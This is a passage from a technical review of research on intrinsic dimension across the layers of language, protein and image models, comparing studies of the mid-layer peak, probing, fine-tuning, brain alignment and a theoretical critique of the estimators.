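Cheng and colleagues also compared the position and height of the humps with surprisal, which measures how improbable a model finds the tokens that actually come next, so lower values are better. Models whose hump began earlier had lower surprisal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01). Higher humps also tended to go with lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker and could be due to chance (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each correlation uses 15 combinations of model and corpus, which are not independent because they come from only five models.

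*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It again used clouds of 10,000 last-token vectors, taken from 100-word Wikitext passages, and estimated their dimension with TwoNN. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models. It peaked a second time in the late layers of OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B, but not in those of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B.

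The results for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found a second peak in both models. The second peak must therefore depend partly on the measurement. Cheng and colleagues used shorter text, more than one source and much larger neighbourhoods, and neither study alone can show which difference mattered. Both studies found the peak in the middle layers despite these differences.

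Text length has an uncertain effect on the height of the profile. Cheng and colleagues got very similar results for Pythia and OPT on the Pile when they used 128 tokens instead of 20. Baroni and colleagues found that the highest estimate for a set of texts largely followed the length of the texts. Their shorter examples were sentences built from a template, such as a chain of clauses of the form "the tutor is writing", and the ID rose as they lengthened the chain from two clauses to four. Each added clause brings a noun and a verb that vary from one sentence to the next, so the longer sentences differ from one another in more independent ways. This could raise the ID regardless of any effect of length itself.

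The shape of the profile can also depend on the kind of text the model is processing. Baroni and colleagues found a clear peak for sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", at the same layers as for ordinary text. They found no clear peak for sentences such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". For another set of sentences, which tested how models handle ambiguity, the ID mostly declined with depth.

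The hump also appears in much smaller models. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, tested two sizes each of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each layer's point cloud contained about 1,800 vectors, one for every token in a sample of Wikitext passages. In all six models the ID rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The peaks ranged from 19.2 to 22.1 with TwoNN and from 23.1 to 29.8 with the MLE. The MLE's final-layer values ranged from 11.2 to 17.4. These peaks exclude the starting embeddings, for which the MLE returned inflated values. Mabrok calls the profile an hourglass, although it is highest in the middle, where an hourglass is narrowest.

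### Shuffled text and untrained networks

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the hump depends on meaningful input. They shuffled all the tokens in each corpus, then cut the result into 20-token sequences. This keeps the frequency of every token but destroys grammar and meaning. The ID of shuffled text stayed low throughout the network, and in the middle layers it was lower than that of ordinary text. If the estimate only reflected how unpredictable the input is, we would expect shuffled text to have the higher ID, because random tokens are harder to predict than sentences.

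Differences in neighbourhood scale are unlikely to explain why ordinary text had a higher peak than shuffled text. Cheng and colleagues chose k, which sets this scale, separately for the two kinds of text, and the values sometimes differed. For OLMo-7B on Bookcorpus, for example, k was 32 for the ordinary text and 8 for the shuffled text. But in OPT and Pythia they used the same k for both versions of Bookcorpus, and ordinary text still had the higher peak.

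Untrained networks do not share a common profile. Cheng and colleagues found no peak in untrained language models, and the largest iGPT model had a flat profile before training. In an untrained ResNet-152, the estimate fell from 45 near the input to 18, but in the smaller untrained ResNet that Recanatesi and colleagues studied, the local estimate rose through nearly the whole network. Recanatesi and colleagues also used a different estimator and measured one class at a time, so the two ResNet results are difficult to compare directly.

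Recanatesi and colleagues also noticed that some features of the profile were present before training. Convolutional layers tended to raise the local ID, and fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, tended to lower it. Classifiers usually have convolutional layers first and fully connected layers last, so part of the rise and fall in their ID could come from the order of the layers. Training then raised the local ID slightly in the early layers and lowered it considerably in the final ones.

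### How the profile develops during training

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* follows ResNet-152 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. The peak in ID across the layers was in place after 8 to 13 epochs. The rest of training mainly lowered the ID in the layers towards the output, while the first 10 to 30 layers changed little.

Valeriani and colleagues found a similar order of events in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model. The early peak appeared within the first 10,000 of 500,000 training steps, when the rest of the profile still looked like that of an untrained network. Most of the drop to the plateau happened between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Over the same period, the ID of the last layers began to rise towards its value at the input.

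By step 260,000 of a million, the largest iGPT model had a fully formed first peak in intrinsic dimension at around layer 12, but no second peak. The estimate at layer 41 then rose from 24.3 to 26.3 by step 520,000, and to 28 by the end of training. The minimum between the peaks fell only from 25 to 24.2, so the second peak came almost entirely from the rise in the later layers.

Cheng and colleagues followed Pythia from step 512 to step 143,000 and found that the ID increased in all layers and the hump became more pronounced. In ResNet-152 and ESM-2, by contrast, training lowered the ID in part of the profile. For two of the three corpora, Cheng and colleagues used k = 4 at step 512 and k = 32 or more later. Smaller neighbourhoods often give higher estimates, so this change probably made the growth look smaller than it was.

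### Principal components in feed-forward layers

A much larger survey of language models used principal components instead of neighbour distances (Kim, 2026, *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*). It covered 58 models from 14 families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The MLP in a transformer layer, also called a feed-forward network (FFN), expands a token's vector into a longer one and then projects it back to its original length. Kim analysed the longer vector just before the projection, for about 100,000 tokens from 50 texts.

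Kim counts the principal components needed for the average cosine between these vectors and their reconstructions to reach 0.99. Kim then divides this count by the number of entries in a vector and plots the result by layer. Kim calls this intrinsic dimensionality, but it is a linear measure and can differ greatly from the ID.

In 76% of the models, Kim's measure of the feed-forward layers averaged higher in the middle third of the network than in the outer thirds, a profile Kim calls middle-heavy. Such a profile need not be a smooth hump. The exceptions were mostly models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and members of the OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, whose profiles are relatively flat. Yet Cheng et al. and Baroni et al. found a hump in the neighbour-based ID of the residual stream in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The two measures can therefore show different patterns within the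 same model family.

The profile also depends on where within a layer it is measured. Kim took measurements at four other points in the feed-forward networks of six models. At the output, which the layer adds to the residual stream, the profile was middle-heavy in all six. In five of them, it correlated with the profile from before the projection at between 0.70 and 0.95. OLMo-2-7B was the exception, because its profile before the projection was not middle-heavy. At one intermediate point inside the feed-forward network, the profile was not middle-heavy in five of the six models.

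The choice of corpus made less difference. Kim compared five English corpora and a Chinese one for Qwen3-8B, and the profiles from any two of them correlated at 0.94 or higher. None of these corpora was as uniform as the template sentences of Baroni and colleagues, so more uniform text could still have a stronger effect.

A randomly initialized Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91% of the available components on average, and its profile was not middle-heavy, so the trained model's middle-heavy shape must come from training. Kim also followed 21 training runs and measured how uneven each profile was by the standard deviation of its values across layers. Unevenness grew at first in 20 of the runs and later declined by more than 10% in 10 of the 21. In OLMo-2-7B it fell by 53% from its maximum, which may help explain why the finished model is an exception. It stayed close to its maximum in all eight Pythia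 runs. Cheng and colleagues followed only Pythia through training, so it is unknown whether the hump in other models also grows and then flattens.

### Height, position and number of peaks

Valeriani and colleagues and Mabrok both used TwoNN and reported the heights of their peaks for several model sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Points in the cloud | Peak ID | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 25,299 protein averages | 20 | Valeriani and colleagues |
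| ESM-2 | 650 million | 25,299 protein averages | 25 | Valeriani and colleagues |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 25,299 protein averages | 32 | Valeriani and colleagues |
| iGPT | 76 million | 90,000 image averages | 25 | Valeriani and colleagues |
| iGPT | 455 million | 90,000 image averages | 28 | Valeriani and colleagues |
| iGPT | 1.4 billion | 90,000 image averages | 32 | Valeriani and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | about 1,800 tokens | 19.2 | Mabrok |
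| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | about 1,800 tokens | 20.2 | Mabrok |
| OPT | 125 million | about 1,800 tokens | 19.5 | Mabrok |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | about 1,800 tokens | 20.9 | Mabrok |
| Pythia | 160 million | about 1,800 tokens | 21.7 | Mabrok |
| Pythia | 1 billion | about 1,800 tokens | 22.1 | Mabrok |

In every family, the larger model has the higher peak. The increase is substantial for ESM-2 and iGPT but at most 1.4 units for Mabrok's language models. Mabrok emphasizes how similar the peaks are across architectures and sizes, but the small samples could partly explain this similarity. With 1,800 points and an ID of 20, the standard error is about 0.5 even under ideal conditions. Sparse samples also lower high estimates more than low ones, which would shrink any real difference between models.

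Using 10,000 points per cloud, Cheng and colleagues found that the peak intrinsic dimension in Pythia grew with model size. It rose much more from the 2.8-billion-parameter model to the 6.9-billion one than from the 6.9-billion one to the 12-billion one. The peak did not grow in proportion to the ambient dimensions of the three models, which are 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120.

The main peak usually comes before the middle of the network. It lies about 22% of the way through ResNet-152, 25% through the largest iGPT model, and within the first third of ESM-2. In four of the five language models that Cheng and colleagues studied, intrinsic dimension is high from roughly 20% to 60% of the depth. OPT-6.7B is the outlier, at about 53% to 72%. It has the same number of layers and the same ambient dimension as the other four, so neither can explain the delay.

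ID profiles vary most after the peak. In many classifiers the ID is lowest at the output. In ESM-2 it is lowest on the plateau, and in both ESM-2 and iGPT it returns to about its input value at the end. The number of peaks can change with model size, as in iGPT, where only the two larger models have a second peak. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* cites work on variational autoencoders, which pass data through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. Their ID profiles change shape once that layer has more coordinates than the data's ID.

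## Competing accounts of what the peak means

Researchers disagree about what a network does at the layers where its estimated ID is highest. Cheng and colleagues argue that language models complete their first abstract analysis of a text at the peak. Valeriani and colleagues find the most meaningful representations after the peak, where the ID is low. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* links the peak to the point where a model settles on an answer. These accounts use different vectors and different tests of what the vectors contain, which explains part of the disagreement.

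### Information imbalance

To compare layers, Cheng and colleagues use information imbalance, which depends only on the order of each text's neighbours. For each text, they find its nearest neighbour in layer A and then look up how that neighbour ranks in layer B, where the nearest text has rank 1, the next nearest has rank 2, and so on. With N texts, the measure is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σ rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the rank in B of the text nearest to text i in A. If the two layers agree on every nearest neighbour, all the ranks are 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is almost 0. If the neighbours in A have no relation to those in B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. For a cloud of 10,000 texts, Δ = 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour in A is on average the 500th nearest in B.

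The measure can give different values in the two directions. If A gives the latitude and longitude of towns and B gives only the latitude, Δ(A → B) is small because towns that are close in A must have similar latitudes. Δ(B → A) is large, since towns with the same latitude can be on different continents. A low Δ(A → B) therefore means that A contains most of the neighbourhood information in B, but B may lack much of what is in A.

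Cheng and colleagues computed the imbalance from each layer to the first layer. In Llama-3-8B, OPT, Pythia and Mistral, it has a local peak at about the same layers as the ID, though the pattern in OLMo is less clear. Texts that are neighbours at the ID peak are therefore often far apart in the first layer. Near the input, the last token's vector mostly reflects that token alone, so neighbouring texts there probably end in the same or similar words. By the peak, the model groups texts differently. Cheng and colleagues take the new grouping to be more abstract, but the imbalance shows only that the grouping has changed.

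They also compared layers from different models. When both layers are at their models' peaks, the imbalance is mostly below 0.1, so the models arrange the same texts in similar ways. Pythia and OPT have the highest peaks, and their peak layers predict the neighbourhoods in other models better than those models predict theirs. Between Pythia and OPT, the imbalance is very small in both directions. The imbalance is also low for some pairs of layers outside the peaks, so models can agree without a high ID.

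This agreement between models depends somewhat on the measure. Cheng and colleagues tried three alternatives. CKA gave broadly similar results, but representational similarity analysis (which compares all the pairwise distances in two layers) and neighbourhood overlap (the measure Valeriani and colleagues use) gave no interpretable pattern.

### Probes and transfer to other tasks

Cheng and colleagues trained probes to find out what information the peak layers contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a layer's hidden states. If it succeeds, the information is present in a form the classifier can use, although the model itself may not use it. Their probes had one hidden layer of 200 units, and they trained a separate one for every task and layer, with five random starts each.

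Two of the tasks concern the surface of a sentence. In one, the probe must place the sentence in one of five length ranges, and in the other, it must identify which of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contains. Accuracy on the length task starts to drop sharply at or shortly before the onset of the ID peak. Accuracy on the word task falls after the first few layers and tends to recover after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model needs concrete words again as it prepares to predict the next token.

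Three other tasks depend on grammar or meaning. The probe must detect whether two adjacent words are swapped, two clauses are in the wrong order, or a random word has replaced a noun or verb, as in "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility". Accuracy on these tasks generally reaches its maximum during the peak and then stays roughly constant. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probes performed at chance, so they were not simply memorizing arbitrary patterns.

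OPT is the most useful comparison because its peak comes about ten layers later than in the other four models. Its sentence-length accuracy stays fairly stable until the late peak begins, and its grammar and meaning probes also level off later. If probe accuracy improved with depth at a fixed rate, it would not follow the peak. Baroni and colleagues confirmed the broad alignment between ID peaks and probe accuracy in six models, three of which were not in the earlier study.

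The choice of tasks limits what the probing results can show about when a model first processes grammar. Cheng and colleagues left out five of the ten tasks in the original collection. They excluded two, on the structure of the sentence's parse tree, because the results were hard to interpret. The other three concerned tense and whether the subject and object were singular or plural. The probes did very well on these at every layer, and Cheng and colleagues suspected that they were using accidental cues. The probes may also have done well because some grammatical information is already available well before the peak.

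The levelling-off also marks only the depth by which the information has become available. The probes do equally well at the peak and in the layers after it, so their results cannot be used to tell the two apart. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model extracts the information at the peak and passes it on to later layers.

They found the same pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to detect toxic online comments. Accuracy rose through the early layers until the peak and stayed about as high in the layers after it, even though they had measured the peak on unrelated text.

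The correlation of 0.65 between an earlier onset of the peak and lower surprisal also fits the abstraction account, because a model that finishes its analysis sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction. But the correlation is based on 15 points from only five models. If each model counted once, a rank correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction would arise by chance about 23% of the time. OPT also accounts for most of the spread in onset, though it contributes only three of the points.

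All of this evidence is correlational. Cheng and colleagues compared curves across layers, but they did not change the ID of a layer to see whether its linguistic information changed too. They propose constraining the dimension of individual layers as one way to test the link.

### Meaning in the valley

Valeriani and colleagues measure neighbourhood overlap, the average fraction of a point's k nearest neighbours that two layers share. If seven of a protein's ten nearest neighbours at one layer are also among its ten nearest at the next, its overlap is 0.7. Averaging over N points gives

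χ = (1/N) Σ (shared neighbours of point i) / k.

In ESM-2, the overlap between consecutive layers is about 0.5 over the first 40% of the network, where the ID rises and falls, so about half of a protein's neighbours change at each layer. On the low-ID plateau, the larger models keep more than 90% of the neighbours from one layer to the next. The change is milder and more gradual in iGPT, where the overlap rises from about 0.7 around the first peak to about 0.9 afterwards. Neighbourhoods change again in the last layers of both families. The overlap and the information imbalance agree on one point, that the network rearranges its inputs around the peak.

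The two accounts differ on where meaning appears. To measure this, Valeriani and colleagues replaced the second layer with labels, so that the overlap became the fraction of a point's neighbours that share its label. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group of proteins with a common ancestor and similar structure. They used 10,256 sequences from 288 superfamilies. They excluded neighbours from the same family, a smaller group of closer relatives, to detect remote homologs, which share a structure despite very different amino acid sequences.

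The starting vectors contain almost no information about remote homology. The overlap rises through the peak, reaches about 0.8 on the plateau and falls to about 0.4 in the last hidden layer. Biologists search for related proteins by looking for nearby vectors, so the choice of layer matters in practice. In a test on another protein model, searching in a plateau layer instead of the last layer improved accuracy by about 6%.

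For images, the labels were 300 ImageNet classes with 300 pictures each, and Valeriani and colleagues looked at 30 neighbours per picture. The highest label overlap was 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 in the small, medium and large iGPT models, compared with about 0.003 for randomly chosen neighbours. In all three models, it occurred about 40% of the way through the network. The two larger models have an ID minimum between two peaks at this depth. The small model has no such minimum, so the images can be grouped by class without one.

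Valeriani and colleagues compare these networks to an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. On this view, the meaningful grouping deteriorates in the later layers because they restore the detail needed to predict missing amino acids or pixels.

Their preliminary work on language gave a similar result. On short sentences from film reviews, Llama-2-70B had three ID peaks and two valleys, and neighbours were most likely to share a sentiment in the first valley, about 30% of the way through the network. Cheng and colleagues' sentiment classifiers reached full accuracy during the peak.

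### Why the peak and valley results differ

A trained classifier and a nearest-neighbour test can give different results on the same vectors. For example, a layer might represent film reviews with two coordinates, one for sentiment and one for topic. A positive review of a war film is at (1, 0), a negative review of a war film is at (−1, 0), and a positive review of a comedy is at (1, 5). A linear classifier can classify the sentiment of all three correctly from the first coordinate. But the positive war-film review is 2 away from the negative one and 5 away from the positive comedy review, so its nearest neighbour has the opposite sentiment.

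Now suppose a later layer shrinks the topic coordinate to a fifth of its size. The comedy review moves to (1, 1) and becomes the nearest neighbour, at a distance of 1. The nearest-neighbour test improves, while the classifier does as well as before. Shrinking irrelevant variation like this can also lower the estimated ID. Meaning could therefore become available to a classifier at the peak and then dominate the distances in the valley, as the two sets of results suggest.

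Cheng and colleagues offer this difference in probes and the choice of vectors as a partial explanation. They used the vector of the last token in each text, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors over the whole sequence. Averaging can smooth out details that vary from token to token and keep what the tokens have in common, such as the class of an image. The last token's vector also has to support the prediction of the next token.

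Averaging over positions does not necessarily change the shape of the profile. In an image classifier tested on CIFAR-10 pictures, Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging lowered the ID, especially in the early layers, but left the hump in place. The same may not be true of last-token and averaged vectors in a language model. The networks also differ in what they process and how they learn, so the two accounts could each be right about different models.

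Some of the conflict may come from differences in where the peak is taken to end. Cheng and colleagues count the first part of the fall as part of the peak, while Valeriani and colleagues describe meaning as emerging while the ID falls. If a probe's performance levels off on this part of the slope, the same result can count as evidence for abstraction "at the peak" or "during compression". A direct comparison would need both kinds of probe on the same vectors.

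### Commitment to an answer

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* studies the last-token vectors of 28 models on multiple-choice questions. To see when the answer emerges, it uses the logit lens, which passes the residual stream after each layer directly to the final step that turns a vector into next-token scores. Accuracy at a layer is the share of questions for which the correct answer scores highest.

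The ID hump appears mainly in the MLP outputs, which are added to the residual stream. The ID of the residual stream changes more smoothly, often in one direction. For COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, the MLP outputs have a sharp ID peak, and the accuracy of the residual stream rises as the ID falls. The hump appeared only where a model did well above chance. The paper interprets the hump as an expansion followed by compression just before the model commits to an answer.

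The evidence for this timing is uneven. On science questions from MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, the paper reports a flatter ID profile and accuracy that rises steadily, but also that the sharpest increase in accuracy always follows the peak. The ID curve comes from the MLP outputs, while the accuracy curve comes from answers read from the residual stream. A sharp change in what the MLPs add does not have to coincide with a sharp change in the accumulated total.

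On arithmetic problems, by contrast, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise just after the ID of the residual stream reached a low point. If commitment follows a peak for one kind of question and a valley for another, neither shape is enough to identify it. The logit lens may also miss an answer that an intermediate layer contains in a form the final step cannot yet decode.

The paper also tests whether the last layer's ID predicts accuracy, as Ansuini and colleagues found for image classifiers. Within the LLaMA family, lower ID correlated with higher accuracy, though how strongly varied widely between datasets. The correlation disappeared when the comparison included all models that beat the baseline. The paper calls its evidence correlational and says that the order in which the peak and the rise in accuracy occur gives only a weak hint of a causal link.

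### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers can also change how a model approaches a task and see whether the ID changes too. Few-shot prompting does this by adding a few solved examples to the prompt, without changing the model's weights, while fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods in six models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. It estimates the ID from the last-token vectors of 9,181 MMLU questions on 57 subjects, using GRIDE at k = 16.

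In Llama-3-8B, the ID rises from 2.5 after the first attention step to a peak at about layer 16 of 32, then falls sharply over the next three layers. The peak is 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. In the last part of the network, the ID continues to fall gradually with examples but rises again without them.

Doimo and colleagues also looked for clusters, which are dense regions of points separated by sparser ones. They compared the clusters with the subjects of the questions using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match. In Llama-3-8B, the index reached 0.82 with five examples, but less than 0.27 without examples. At layer 4, 75 of the 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their points from a single subject. Related subjects, such as physics, chemistry and mathematics, had neighbouring clusters.

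These subject clusters form about twelve layers before the ID peak. Because a question's subject is part of its meaning, this early semantic grouping is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the abstraction account. However, the test set comes with only five example questions per subject. If each prompt takes its examples from the question's own subject, as is usual, all the five-example prompts for that subject contain the same example text in different orders. This repetition could produce much of the clustering without any abstract understanding of the subject.

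After the peak, the points are grouped more by answer. Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B has four or five large clusters between layers 20 and 30, and over 90% of the points within them share an answer letter. The index for answers rises to about 0.25 in this model and 0.45 in Llama-3-70B. Fine-tuning also changes the second half of the network most. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap between a point's neighbours before and after fine-tuning falls from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17.

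This change halfway through the network fits the idea that models shift from processing the question to producing the answer around the peak. But two results suggest that the ID peak and the answer clusters are not essential to that change. In Llama-3-8B with five examples, the index for answers stays below 0.05, even though the model is about as accurate as the fine-tuned one. Llama-2-7B has no ID peak, but the number of clusters and how well they match subjects and answers still change in the middle of the network.

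Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about which method gives the higher ID. They used TwoNN to estimate the ID of four models on eight datasets, with 5,000 validation prompts per dataset. With at least five examples in the prompt, the ID was higher at all layers than after fine-tuning. The ID profiles of fine-tuned models stayed close to the profile without examples. Both studies ran Llama-3-8B on MMLU.

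The different estimators and neighbourhood scales may account for some of the disagreement. When Janapati and Ji compared TwoNN with the MLE over 50 neighbours, the estimates correlated at 0.7, so the two estimators could rank a pair of conditions differently. The length of fine-tuning also matters. In a separate experiment, Janapati and Ji fine-tuned for 15 passes through the training data, and the ID sometimes fell at first but generally rose later. Their main comparison stopped after four passes, while Doimo and colleagues trained until the model was about as accurate as with five examples.

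The number of examples has no simple effect either. Janapati and Ji found that the average ID across layers generally rose until there were about five to ten examples, then levelled off or fell. In five of six experiments, accuracy was at or near its best where the average ID was highest. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports that more examples lower the ID at the last layer. This can be true even if examples raise the ID elsewhere. In Doimo and colleagues' profiles for Llama-3-8B, the prompts with examples have the higher peak, but their ID keeps falling towards the output.

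A higher ID does not reliably accompany better answers. In Janapati and Ji's tests on the sentiment dataset SST-2, fine-tuned models had a lower ID than models given ten examples in the prompt, but averaged higher accuracy (94.4% versus 83.2%). The peak appeared consistently when models classified news articles by topic, but not when they judged whether two questions had the same meaning. This variation between tasks is a problem for any account that treats the peak as a necessary step in language processing.

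### How sentence structure affects the ID

Differences in vocabulary, topic and length between texts can all affect the ID. Baroni and colleagues controlled for them by comparing almost identical sentences. One set links four short clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", while the other replaces every "and" with "that", which nests the clauses inside one another. The rest of the wording is the same, so a difference in ID must come from how the model processes the connecting word and the structure it creates.

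In all six models, the two ID profiles overlap at first and then separate, with the nested sentences higher from that point on. The separation begins just before or during the peak for ordinary text in five models, and considerably earlier in Qwen. Information imbalance also shows that, from about the peak onwards in five of the six models, the nested sentences predict the neighbourhoods of the matching "and" sentences better than the "and" sentences predict theirs. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to the extra relation that a nested sentence expresses, such as what the blacksmith is babbling about.

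Another comparison changes the position of a relative clause. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", because the clause separates "potters" from its verb. The harder sentences have the higher ID, but mainly in the layers before the peak for ordinary text. After the peak, the profiles merge or reverse order. The easier sentences end inside the relative clause, so their last token may have a more complex role. Such effects are difficult to avoid because the measurement uses only the last token.

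The last comparison is between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. In "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either the friend or the mother could have given birth. Changing "friend" to "boy" removes the ambiguity. The ambiguous sentences generally have a slightly higher ID, but the difference is not specific to the peak.

The nested sentences give the abstraction account its most specific support, because the model distinguishes the two structures at about the layers the account predicts. The other comparisons show that the ID also responds to linguistic difficulty at other depths. In each pair, the more complex sentences also have higher surprisal, but unpredictability alone is unlikely to explain their higher ID, since shuffled text is very unpredictable and has a low ID. These comparisons vary the input, so they show that structure affects the ID, but not that the model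 needs a high ID to process the structure. Removing layers tests their importance more directly, and in four of the six models, removing layers at the peak affected predictions for nested sentences especially strongly.

### Comparisons with the brain

Comparing hidden states with brain recordings does not require choosing linguistic probes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts a person's fMRI responses to language from a language model's hidden states, and test it on language not used for fitting. For example, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses 95 stories for fitting and three for testing. Hidden states from the middle layers usually predict the responses better than those from the output layers.

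*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports a strong correspondence across layers between intrinsic dimension and how well the hidden states predict brain responses. Cheng and Antonello propose that a language model first composes the meaning of the text and then uses it for prediction. As training continues, the composition phase takes up fewer layers, which is consistent with the link between an early peak and low surprisal.

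Cheng and Antonello also give initial evidence that the correspondence comes mainly from the composition of meaning rather than from next-word prediction. This favours the abstraction account over the idea that the peak marks commitment to an output. But the match between the two curves is still a correlation. Layers with a high ID may also give a regression more varied information, which could improve its predictions even if the model and the brain process language differently.

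## Whether the estimates track the dimension of the representations

Schulte and Rügamer argue that a point cloud cannot gain dimensions from one layer to the next, at least under the exact definition of pointwise dimension. Every account of the peak in estimated ID assumes that it does, in some sense, when the estimate rises. Their argument applies to TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE because all three are meant to estimate pointwise dimension, and would approach it if the sample grew indefinitely and the neighbours became arbitrarily close.

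### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

The argument starts from how far a layer can stretch distances. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that no two points end up more than L times as far apart as they were before. Multiplication by a fixed set of weights, ReLU, pooling, the usual normalization steps and residual addition are all Lipschitz. A composition of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, so a network made of these parts is too.

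Self-attention is an exception because no single L works for inputs of unlimited size. An L does exist for any bounded set of inputs, and Schulte and Rügamer restrict the claim to such a set. They do the same for operations with sudden jumps, such as selecting only the few highest-scoring options.

A Lipschitz function cannot raise the pointwise dimension. If a layer with Lipschitz constant L sends x to y, every point within distance ρ of x lands within distance Lρ of y, so the ball of radius Lρ around y has at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around x. Suppose the input cloud is two-dimensional and the ball around x has probability cρ². Writing r for Lρ, the ball around y then has probability at least (c/L²)r². In a three-dimensional cloud the probability would shrink like r³, which falls below (c/L²)r² once r is small enough. The output can therefore have at most two dimensions.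 A larger L lowers the constant in front of r² but does not change the exponent.

The dimension can still fall, as when ReLU collapses a line segment of negative values to a single point. The true dimension must therefore stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

Estimated dimension rises across the early layers, although the true dimension does not rise from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer reproduced this rise in image classifiers and in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using the last-token vectors of 10,000 Wikitext prompts for the language models. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. An estimator that returned half the true dimension at every layer would give a profile of the wrong height, but the profile would never rise. The same is true of any estimate that depends only on the true dimension and increases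 with it. Researchers who treat the estimates as lower bounds and compare only the shape of the profile assume such a relationship, and the early rise contradicts that assumption.

Mixing different kinds of data does not seem to explain why the estimates rise over the early layers. Pictures of dogs and pictures of ships could lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions, but the theorem applies to each manifold on its own. Schulte and Rügamer also estimated the ID separately for each of the seven largest ImageNet classes, and the single-class estimates rose over the early layers too.

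### Text has dimension zero

For language models, the exact definition gives a dimension of zero. A vocabulary is finite and every text has a finite length, so all possible texts could be listed one after another, even with no upper limit on length. Each position in a text produces one hidden state per layer, so the possible hidden states at a layer can also be listed. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a set of points that can be listed this way has dimension zero.

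Each state on the list has some positive probability c, and a ball around it contains at least that much probability however small the ball is. The quotient log P / log r in the definition therefore goes to zero as the radius r shrinks. With a probability of one in a million and a radius of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the quotient is 0.06.

Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this to images. A digital image can also take only finitely many values, but they treat these as rounded versions of continuous ones, since the light in a scene can vary smoothly. There is no comparable continuum between the tokens "cat" and "dog".

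The proof is sound, but it depends on distances far smaller than any in a real sample. Dots printed on a very fine grid also have dimension zero, yet the number of dots in a circle of radius r grows like r² as long as the circle is much wider than the grid spacing. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and researchers measure 10,000 of them. Treating hidden states as a sample from something continuous is an idealization, as it is for pixels, and researchers disagree about whether it is a good one for text.

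The idealization clearly fails at the input, where two texts of equal length that end in a full stop have the same last-token embedding. The distance between them is zero, so the ratio of neighbour distances may be undefined. The idealization becomes more plausible once attention has mixed in the rest of the text.

### The distance between real neighbours

Two objections limit what follows from the theorem. Both are deductions from the definitions and have no experiment behind them.

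First, the theorem concerns balls whose radius shrinks to zero, whereas an estimator uses the distances between actual neighbours. Suppose 100 points are scattered evenly over a flat ribbon 1 unit long and 0.001 wide. Their average spacing along the ribbon is 0.01, ten times its width, so they lie nearly on a line and an estimator returns about 1. If a layer with Lipschitz constant L = 1,000 stretches the width a thousandfold, the ribbon becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, even though the true dimension was 2 all along.

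Revealing the second dimension before the stretch would take a lot more data. The ribbon needs about 32,000 points for a ball with a radius of one tenth of the ribbon's width to contain one neighbour on average. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of narrow directions.

The proof of the theorem contains the same gap. It relates a ball of radius r after the layer to a ball of radius r/L before it. This makes no difference in the limit, but at a fixed r it compares the output at one scale with the input at a much finer one.

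A rising estimate can reflect a real change, because the layer may have enlarged differences that were already present but too small to affect the distances between neighbours. Facco and colleagues wanted something similar from an estimator when they preferred the number of directions in which a molecule moves freely to the full 3N coordinates. This possibility also weakens some interpretations of the peak, since a network that stretches narrow directions creates no new independent quantities, although it may make existing ones easier for later layers to use.

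Schulte and Rügamer call the estimated patterns "not at all indicative" of the underlying intrinsic dimension. They are right about the exact dimension, but the theorem does not apply to the number of directions that matter at a given distance, which can rise under a Lipschitz map. The estimators still underestimate this number when it is large, so a rise in the estimate does not prove that this number rose either.

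### States that depend on other tokens

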